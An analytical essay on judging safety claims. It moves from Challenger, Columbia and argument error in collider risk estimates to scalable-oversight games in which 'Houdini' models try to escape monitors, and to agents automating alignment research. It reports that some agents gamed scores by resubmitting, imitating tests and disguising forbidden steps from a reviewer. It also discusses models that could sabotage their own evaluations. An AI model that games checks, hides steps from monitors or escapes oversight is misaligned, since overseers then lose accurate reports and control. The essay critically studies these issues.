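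The Commission mainly blamed a flawed decision process. It thought the people with the authority to stop the launch lacked the facts and would probably have stopped it if they had known them. This fits the night of 27 January well, but it explains less about the year before. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed briefing that covered every known case of O-ring damage, but they also said it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought this briefing gave headquarters enough reason to fix the joint before the next flight. Headquarters kept flying anyway, so better communication on the last night might not have been enough to stop the launch.

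The House committee made this its main criticism. It agreed that Marshall should have passed on the engineers' concerns, but thought the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol. They knew about the damage, never suggested grounding the shuttle and chose a 27-month programme of repairs while flights continued. This answers the objection about the August briefing, but it doesn't explain why so many experienced people made the same mistake for so long. The committee also complained that NASA circulated so much information that managers had trouble picking out what was important, which suggests that communication mattered too.

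In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain why NASA kept flying the shuttle despite repeated O-ring damage. She described a process she called "normalization of deviance". Engineers find something the design did not allow for, such as a scorched O-ring, analyse it, decide that the risk is acceptable and fly again. When the shuttle returns safely, they come to expect the damage, and they judge the next case against that expectation instead of the original design. In her account, this can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly putting lives at undue risk.

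The history of the joint fits this pattern closely. NASA at first expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings, then accepted some erosion, and kept flying even after erosion in a nozzle joint had exceeded the calculated maximum. Feynman compared the process to Russian roulette, because each safe flight persuaded people that they could lower their standards a little.

One objection to Vaughan's account is that some engineers never came to see the O-ring damage as normal. In 1979 the head of Marshall's solid motor branch signed a memo calling Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable", and by late 1985 Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors. Vaughan could reply that others with serious worries still helped to keep the shuttle flying. Seven weeks before the launch, for example, McDonald signed Thiokol's request to close the O-ring problem.

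The House committee found that Reinartz may have violated NASA policy by not reporting the teleconference to Moore. Aldrich testified that the programme required critical problems to be reported to Level II and then to Level I. Mulloy and Reinartz may have sincerely believed that they had settled the problem, but they were not supposed to decide that by themselves.

The third objection is that gradual acceptance explains why NASA was still using the joint in January 1986 better than it explains the launch itself. The forecast temperature was far outside anything the managers had learned to treat as normal. The shifted burden of proof and the failure to tell Aldrich explain the decision to launch better than gradual acceptance does.

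### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day and expected to lose one about every 270 years.

Neither figure came from a long record of flights, and Feynman had relied partly on asking a handful of people. The shuttle's final record allows a comparison. It had flown 135 missions when NASA retired it in 2011, and the crew died on two of them, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The risk varied between flights, but no reasonable adjustment for that would make the managers'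 figure plausible.

A manager who believes the normal risk is 1 in 100,000 has little reason to think a somewhat slower O-ring makes a launch dangerous. Even if cold made an accident a hundred times as likely, he would put the risk at only 1 in 1,000, while an engineer who started from 1 in 100 would expect an accident.

### What changed afterwards

NASA did not launch another shuttle until September 1988. It redesigned the field joint, adding a third O-ring, electric heaters and a metal lip that limited the joint's movement. The new joints held on all 110 remaining flights. Reagan ended most commercial satellite launches on the shuttle, which removed some of the pressure to fly often. NASA never again flew nine missions in a year.

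The Commission also asked NASA to create a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency, set a clear policy on who could impose and remove launch constraints, record the main review meetings, and include astronauts in management and at the readiness reviews. NASA set up the safety office in 1986 and reorganised the shuttle programme so that the centres had less independence.

In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven aboard. NASA had seen foam strikes on many earlier flights and had come to treat them as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The managers were also trying to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and some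 of them had a screensaver that counted down to that date.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded later that year that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. It found that engineers had again had to prove that a situation was unsafe. NASA had a safety office, but many safety staff depended for their funding on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. Vaughan testified to the board and then helped to write its report, so the board's agreement with her theory is not fully independent support for it. But the facts about the foam, the pictures that were never taken and the safety staff's funding do not depend on her theory.

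The board recommended that NASA create a separate technical authority with its own budget and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers, whereas in 1985 Mulloy could waive his own launch constraint.

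## How much a safety calculation shows when it may itself be wrong

Jaffe and colleagues put the risk of a dangerous strangelet below 2 in 100 billion, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and Bethe said that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked how far anyone should trust such claims, given that experts sometimes make mistakes.

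"Probing the Improbable" (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) points out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster assuming that its own argument is sound. The argument's theory, model or calculation may be wrong, which the paper calls argument error. A report cannot fully allow for this, because doing so would take a further argument, which could also be wrong.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

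Let X stand for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. P(X|A) means the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it says one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a careful reader gives it just a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the disaster will probably not happen, so the reader puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 too. The two parts of the formula are then:

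- Argument sound: one in a billion × 0.999, or almost exactly one in a billion.
- Argument flawed: 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second part, so improving the physicists' result from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total. A claim that disaster is impossible, like Bethe's, reduces the first part to zero and leaves the second part unchanged.

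Argument error matters much less when the reported risk is moderate. Ord and colleagues give the example of an estimate rising from 10% to 10.001%, which nobody would notice.

In general, a mistake can just as easily make a risk look too big as too small. But when a report's estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so allowing for a mistake raises the estimate. For the same reason, allowing for a mistake lowers an estimate close to 100%.

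### Errors of theory, model and calculation

To judge how likely an argument is to fail, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is the law of gravity. The model says where the asteroid and the Earth are, how fast they are moving, and whether the other planets matter. The calculation works out from this whether they will collide. All three parts have to hold:

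P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculation correct)

Someone who is 99.9% sure that the theory is adequate, 98% sure that the model is adequate and 99% sure that the arithmetic is correct should be about 97% sure of the whole argument. A theory or model is adequate if it is accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory of gravity, for instance, is not exactly right but is accurate enough to predict the paths of most asteroids.

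One example of a calculation error is the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. Software from Lockheed Martin produced figures in imperial units, but the NASA software that received them was written for metric ones.

A model error led the United States to underestimate the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb it tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb released 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to feed the fusion reaction and treated lithium-7 as inert, but fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, which greatly increased the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

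Castle Bravo's designers understood the nuclear physics but had left out a reaction. Eight years earlier, the same laboratory's report on igniting the atmosphere also depended on a list of reactions, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worried that the air might burn in some way they had not considered. Castle Bravo shows that this worry was reasonable even about excellent physicists who knew the stakes were high, though it does not show that their report was wrong.

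Ord and colleagues illustrate a theory error with the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin, who estimated the Earth's age from its temperature and the way it conducts heat. He got 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true figure. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. A physicist who forgot radioactivity today would be making a model error, because the theory now includes it.

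Verification can catch a mix-up of units, but it would not have helped Kelvin or the designers of Castle Bravo.

### The argument applied to the colliders

Dar and colleagues took around 30 steps to derive a bound of about 2 in a billion per year on the risk from strangelets at Brookhaven. Ord and colleagues suppose that each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error. The chance of at least one error is then about 0.3%, which they say would "easily overshadow" the bound.

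This comparison leaves out a step, because 0.3% is the chance of a mistake and the bound is on the chance of a disaster. The formula multiplies the 0.3% by the chance of disaster if there is a mistake. If that second chance were one in a million, the possibility of a mistake would add about 3 in a billion to the chance of disaster, roughly as much as the bound itself. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, leaves out the same step when he calls a very low computed probability virtually meaningless because the chance of error is far larger.

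A similar confusion can arise with AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a case about cyber misuse and found that confidence in it could fall towards zero, because the argument needed many independent claims to all be true. With 30 such claims, each 95% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 21%. But the other 79% is the chance that at least one claim is false, and in many of those cases no harm would follow.

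The experts who judged Brookhaven's collider safe had missed a serious gap in their argument, but their conclusion held. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored the observer selection effect. Ord and colleagues count this as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety report. After correcting for the effect, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

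For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk:

- Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time.
- Suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. The probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million.
- Suppose also that only 1 in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's has a serious error.
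- The chance of disaster if there is such an error must then be below 0.15%.

They chose these numbers only as an illustration, but thought it would be "overly bold" to assume a figure below 0.15% without an argument for it. They concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final word and asked for more work by a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics.

The 0.15% limit is easier to meet than "Probing the Improbable" suggests. The paper treats the safety report as a single argument, although it has just praised Giddings and Mangano for offering three in sequence, the last of which concerns white dwarfs. A mistake in the white-dwarf calculation would endanger the Earth only if microscopic black holes could also form, last and lose their charge. A physicist could reasonably put the chance of all this below 0.15%, but that would still be a personal judgement. Giddings and Mangano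 never tried to estimate the probability of disaster.

### How much depends on a guess

The weakest term in the formula is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that, for the LHC, "we really have very little idea" what it should be. In their example, a reported risk of one in a billion with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, it makes a very large difference:

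| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

In the last row, argument error only doubles the reported figure. Ord and colleagues answer that even crude estimates are enough to change how people read a safety report. They add that anyone who relies on a very low value should argue for it. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, which seems right when the experiment could destroy the Earth and can be postponed.

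It also raises the worry that the formula would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. It answers that, because nobody knows of any way this could happen, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. This reasoning doesn't apply to the colliders, because physicists had described in print how a disaster might happen.

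Another objection is that Ord and colleagues judged the chance of a flaw partly from medical error rates. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Hospital staff also get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Neither figure is strong evidence about a calculation that physicists have checked for months. Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be less prone to error, but doubt that risk analysts are many orders of magnitude more reliable than hospital staff, who also know that a mistake could kill somebody. They add that journals do not retract every flawed paper. Their argument does not need an exact rate, because even if only 1 argument in 10,000 were flawed, the total risk in their example would be a hundred times the reported figure.

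The last objection is that careful analysts already allow for mistakes by making conservative assumptions. Ord and colleagues reply that this is not enough, because the theory, model or calculation behind an estimate may also be wrong. A conservative assumption protects against error in a quantity the analyst already knows is uncertain. In the ignition report, a deliberately high value for the nitrogen cross section allowed for nitrogen fusing more readily than expected, but no value would have allowed for an overlooked reaction like the one at Castle Bravo.

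The objection is partly right, however. Ord and colleagues require theories and models only to be adequate, but they require calculations to be correct. Many calculation errors are too small to use up a wide margin. Such an error makes an argument incorrect but not unsafe to rely on, so counting it as a failure overstates the risk.

Ord and colleagues also applied this reasoning to their own method. Even if there were a 90% chance that the method was wrong and that readers should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% chance that it was right would raise the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

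### What a second check adds

The chance that a safety argument is wrong never falls to zero, but Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces it. A second reviewer also reduces it, if that reviewer is independent.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the flaws in the analyses they read. If their errors are independent, the second will catch nine out of ten flaws that the first missed, and together they will miss only 1%. But if they trained in the same place, use the same textbook and have identical blind spots, their errors are fully correlated, and together they will still miss 10%.

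Most pairs of reviewers make some mistakes independently and share others. If 5% of flaws are invisible to everyone in the field and the reviewers' other mistakes are independent, two reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws will both miss about 5.3%. Adding more reviewers from the same field cannot bring this below 5%.

Suppose an argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance if the argument is flawed. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1 in 1,000, so the possibility of a flaw adds 1 in 1 million to the risk of disaster. If a second, independent reviewer also finds nothing, that contribution falls to 1 in 10 million. If the second reviewer has the same blind spots as the first, it stays at 1 in 1 million.

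Fermilab, the American laboratory that built some of the LHC's magnets, put their design through four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002. In 2007 a magnet blew up during a test. Johnson recounts that Fermilab's director said he and his colleagues were "dumbfounded" to have missed "some very simple balance of forces". Four independent reviews that each missed 10% of flaws would let only 1 in 10,000 through. A shared blind spot is more likely than four independent misses, although in a machine with so many parts, a rare miss has many chances to occur.

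Reviewers may also all expect the same answer. Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a particular answer when they set up a model tend to reach it. In 2010 Ellis, who had worked on CERN's 2008 safety report, told *Physics World* that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion". He may have been right about the physics, but a reviewer who is already sure of the answer is less likely to look hard for a mistake.

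Ord and colleagues recommend having a "red" team argue that the danger is real, a "blue" team assess it objectively, and the two repeatedly criticise each other's work. They think such methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely. That would require the teams to have different blind spots, which would be hard to arrange if both were hired from the same small field.

### The Compton constant

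The proposed "Compton constant" is an attempt to compute the probability of an AI disaster. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, defines it as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. It is named after the story about Compton's risk limit for Trinity, which the paper gives as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in Buck's article.

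Their calculation concerns a plan called nested scalable oversight. People start with a weak AI that they trust and use it to supervise a somewhat stronger one. If this works, they trust the stronger one and use it to supervise one that is stronger still, and so on. The calculation has four steps:

1. Language models play games in which one of them, the "Guard", tries to stop another, the "Houdini", from getting away with something. In Mafia, five villagers look for the killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a fault hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company.
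2. The results give each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. A Guard with the same rating as its Houdini wins half the time. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins 1 time in 11.
3. A fitted line relates these ratings to general ability. For general ability, they used each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. In theory, a model too weak to play stays at the bottom rating, then improves steadily with ability, and stops improving once it plays perfectly.
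4. The chance that the whole chain of supervision works is the product of the Guards' chances at each link. Three links that each work 90% of the time give 73%. Engels and colleagues choose the number of links that makes the product as large as possible.

When the final AI is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly better than chance, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. According to the researchers' forum post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success in these games falls to nearly zero when the gap reaches about 1,000 points.

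Engels and colleagues also consider the case where people must repeat the whole process at regular intervals and one failure is permanent. With a Compton constant of 10% and one repetition a year, the chance of still being in control falls to 50% after about six and a half years. At 1%, this takes about 69 years.

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had found a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The newspaper did not explain how he got this figure, but the figure matches the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames. The paper is more cautious, saying that its method would estimate the Compton constant once applied to more realistic settings, such as the training of real models.

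### Does argument error undermine it?

Ord and colleagues' objection, in its usual form, does not apply to a computed risk of 90%, because allowing for possible errors in the argument can hardly raise the figure. It can make the figure much lower, though. Suppose a reader would otherwise put the risk at 10% and thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the four games adequately model the real problem. The formula gives 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%, or 18%. The calculation has raised the reader's estimate, but half of the 18% comes from what the reader believed beforehand.

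There are good reasons to doubt the model, some of which Engels and colleagues give themselves:

- They told the Houdinis to cheat or escape. The games therefore estimate how often an AI that always tries will succeed, and leave out how likely it is to try. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats both as necessary for assessing the risk of losing control.
- The models listed in the forum post have general scores between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points. A 400-point gap is wider than this, so the headline results depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the data, as the prediction for Challenger's O-rings did.
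- In Wargames, a third language model narrates the story and decides who won. It liked to bring in a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, who turned up in 12% of the games as someone for the AI to manipulate. Planning an escape in a story is also much easier than escaping.
- Multiplying the chances assumes that the links are independent. If three links that each work 90% of the time all succeeded or failed together, the chain would work 90% of the time instead of 73%. Shared weaknesses make a group of reviewers less useful, but they would make this chain more reliable, because every link has to hold.

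There is also little real-world practice to compare the model with. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

The Singapore Consensus cites the work, fairly, as a research programme for measuring how reliable nested oversight is. Tegmark helped to produce the document, so the citation is not an independent endorsement.

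A more general objection is that nobody should put a percentage on an event with no past cases. A political scientist argues in *We're all going to die?*, an essay from October 2026, that such figures create "an illusion of precision" unless everyone understands them as degrees of personal confidence. This applies directly to figures like that of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Engels and colleagues did count wins and losses, but applying results from the games to the real world takes the same kind of judgement.

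For some decisions, a rough figure is enough. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that Beth Barnes, who heads the AI testing organisation METR, said even a 1% risk of takeover would be too much to impose for the sake of getting AI's benefits sooner. Someone who accepts that limit would make the same decision whether the true figure was 10% or 90%. But experts disagree about whether the risk is anywhere near 1%, and four simple games are unlikely to persuade those who think it is negligible.

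Tegmark told The Guardian that AI companies should calculate the Compton constant themselves, and that a consensus among several of them would create the "political will" for global safety rules. If they all used the same games and the same formula, their agreement would add little, as with reviewers who share blind spots. A low answer would also need more checking than a high one. Suppose a company reported a constant of one in a million, but its model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inadequate, and the risk in that case was 1 in 10. The overall risk would be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the reported figure.

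## Safety research done by AI systems and how it has been checked

AI companies now use their own models for much of their safety research. The models search the literature, propose experiments, write and debug code, grade the results and draft parts of the analysis.

In March 2026, *A3*, by Zhang, Sleight and Benton, described an agent, an AI system that carries out many steps by itself. This agent retrains a language model to remove a safety fault, with little human help. A month later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a summary of a study in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In the study, agents worked on the open question of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wanted to automate the work because alignment had far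 more promising ideas than people to pursue them. They reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents did better than human researchers.

### What a test can score

Suppose a company retrains a model to refuse harmful requests, then tests it on 200 new ones and counts 190 refusals. Anyone with the model and the requests can quickly repeat the count. The company may also claim that the model won't help a terrorist in a future conversation that no one has anticipated. Only the model's later behaviour can confirm that claim, and the test results are evidence for it only to the extent that the 200 requests resemble that conversation.

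Agents are well suited to the first kind of problem, because they can try hundreds of ideas and keep whichever scores best. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults that researchers already had public tests for:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
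| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States under pressure what it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
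| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, the researchers picked a small, freely available model with plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the literature, and then five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model, and the copy tried again. The rules forbade copying a stronger model's answers.

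The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five such tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n fractions and takes the nth root. An agent therefore couldn't score well by excelling on one test and ignoring another. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a single zero makes the whole score zero.

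An agent could still find a trick that worked only on those tests, so each failure also had a hidden test that the agents never saw. The hidden test for prompt injection, for example, had the model use software tools, which the practice tests did not. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. When agents practised on only one test, the improvement did not carry over.

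The researchers then tried the best methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the methods still worked. They also used Petri, a program in which an AI model invents awkward situations and holds a conversation with the model being tested, and a judge scores the tested model's worst behaviour. The retrained models did better than those that had not been retrained for almost every failure and length of conversation.

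### What was verified and what was validated

Much of the verification was automated too. Before each training run, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's code to check that it followed the rules, and another monitor checked that the code matched the written description. People also looked through about 25 questions and 25 answers from each test before accepting it.

The hidden tests and the Petri conversations provided validation only for small models, known faults and conversations of at most five turns. Chen and colleagues call all their tests proxies for how a model behaves once people are using it. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to score.

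The check for whether retraining had made the models worse at other things was much weaker. It rejected a method only if scores on a test of general ability fell by more than chance could explain, and each test had so few questions that this required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics mostly held up. But scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every one of those methods passed.

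Each drop could be chance, but if a score were as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall only about 1 time in 1,000. That figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the ten cases used only five base models and the same questions. Chen and colleagues write in an appendix that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged", but Anthropic told the public that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The company's own copy of the study has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its abstract leaves out the word "largely" before "preserving general capability".

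Chen and colleagues also had one model align a more capable one, which is closer to what AI companies would want. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 had been choosing the training data to raise that score, so the audit was not a fresh test as it had been for the small models.

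### The comparison with 28 researchers

The study's human competitors were 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to write down an idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

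The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of that advantage is luck in the scoring. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error of about 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. Luck can't explain the 65-point gap on deception, but the chance to learn from 150 results might explain much of it. A fairer test would let the researchers see their scores and revise their ideas for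 the same 48 hours.

The agents also did no better in 30 runs that started from a human idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, at least for problems like these. But people had already given the agents a lot of guidance by choosing the faults, selecting the tests and deciding what counted as success. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work in a similar way, with people choosing or building the tests and agents searching for methods.

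### AI reviewers and what they miss

Chen and colleagues scanned the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 then read each suspicious record in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent had submitted the same model again to get a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 it had built training data that imitated a test, and in 8 it had tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none was a method the study reported as its best.

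These 39 are the cases that the monitor caught. The real number is about 49 if it catches 80% of cheating, and 78 if it catches half. To measure a reviewer's error rate, somebody has to plant known faults and count how many it finds. Chen and colleagues mention a benchmark that could help, which tests whether models can detect and repair sabotage in research code. They also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the 2.4% is a poor guide to how often a more determined agent could cheat undetected.

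Claude models filled nearly every role in the study. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 surveyed the literature and was both questioner and judge in the Petri conversations. Models from one company may well share blind spots, as human reviewers from one field can. The study did not measure how often its AI reviewers made the same mistake. Some of its tests used fixed rules instead of an AI judge, so a judge's blind spots could not affect those scores, though a badly designed test still could.

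The agents' own ideas were very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used one family of training techniques. This is not surprising, because the agents had read the same survey and could see one another's results. Copying a good idea is sensible when a score shows that it works, but without a score, agreement among five such agents would be weak evidence that they were right.

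### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions of that kind. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The papers' authors then graded the results.

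Two advantages of this design are that the agents could not look up the answer and that the graders had already spent a long time on the question. The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to anonymous peer reviewers, who are overworked and often disagree.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, the code ran, and the experiments finished. But the agents made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both papers. A check of the code would not have revealed the lack of progress.

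Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that succeeded on half of all such questions would fail both of these 1 time in 4. The graders may also have undervalued an approach unlike theirs, since each was judging a rival attempt at their own problem. The questions were about AI in general, so the study is only indirect evidence about safety research.

The result is consistent with the success of Chen's agents, which got a score after every attempt and could tell within the hour whether an idea had helped. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as progress. Safety research includes both kinds of work, but deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release is mostly like the work Kirgis's agents did.

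Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI does the research needed to align the next. The plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a solution. They worry most that, if the agents get better at producing convincing papers, even honest agents could produce research that looks complete but contains a serious error that neither people nor agents notice. The developers would then release the next model, wrongly believing they had aligned it.

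They argue that much of alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to judge, so mistakes can be both systematic and hard to see. They have not shown how often this happens. The rejected papers are mildly reassuring, because the graders did recognise that the questions remained unanswered. But those graders knew their subjects unusually well, and a company that wants to automate research because it is short of experts can't have an expert check every result.

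### Models that help to assess themselves

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the tests they ran on it. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model "extensively" to debug the software for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company pointed out that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests meant to measure it.

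Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk, for two reasons. It believed its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular if the tests for dangerous goals were among those the model had helped repair.

An ordinary mistake seems more likely than sabotage. Suppose an evaluation crashes two days before release. The model proposes a change that fixes the crash but also skips the hardest questions, and a tired engineer approves it. The card would then report a good score without anyone having lied. Anthropic warned of much the same danger when it wrote that teams may "accept code changes they don't fully understand" as models improve and timetables stay short.

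For the same card, Anthropic also had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could do the whole job of a junior researcher at the company, an ability that would have triggered stricter safeguards. Its automated tests could no longer rule this out, because the model had reached most of the limits set for them. The company relied instead on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with the tools then available or expected soon, although some thought it might with much better ones. These were human judgements, but they came from the developer's own employees and would be hard to check later by measurement.

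AI grading has also become routine. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards, quotes the Opus 4.6 card on a check of 1,000 evaluation transcripts that a model had graded. Few companies would pay people to read that many long transcripts for every release, so the realistic alternative to AI grading is often for people to read a small sample.

By August, a model was commenting on the company's overall argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims about the danger from misaligned models, including that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review is useful verification because it may find a gap in the reasoning. It can't validate the claim, because the model may have a hidden fault that it doesn't notice or report, and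 even without one it has no special knowledge of how other models will behave.

### What outside testers confirmed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a firm called Frontier Design among the outside testers. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development for a sustained period, and the company described the outside testing as "consistent with this determination".

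METR had ten business days of access for its part of the external testing of Opus 5.5, and used five tasks (METR, 2026). It examined whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, but did not try to verify compliance with any particular threshold in the company's policy or assess whether the model was aligned. METR worked unpaid, which helps its independence, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A reader who knew only that outsiders had tested the model might think they had confirmed much more than they did.

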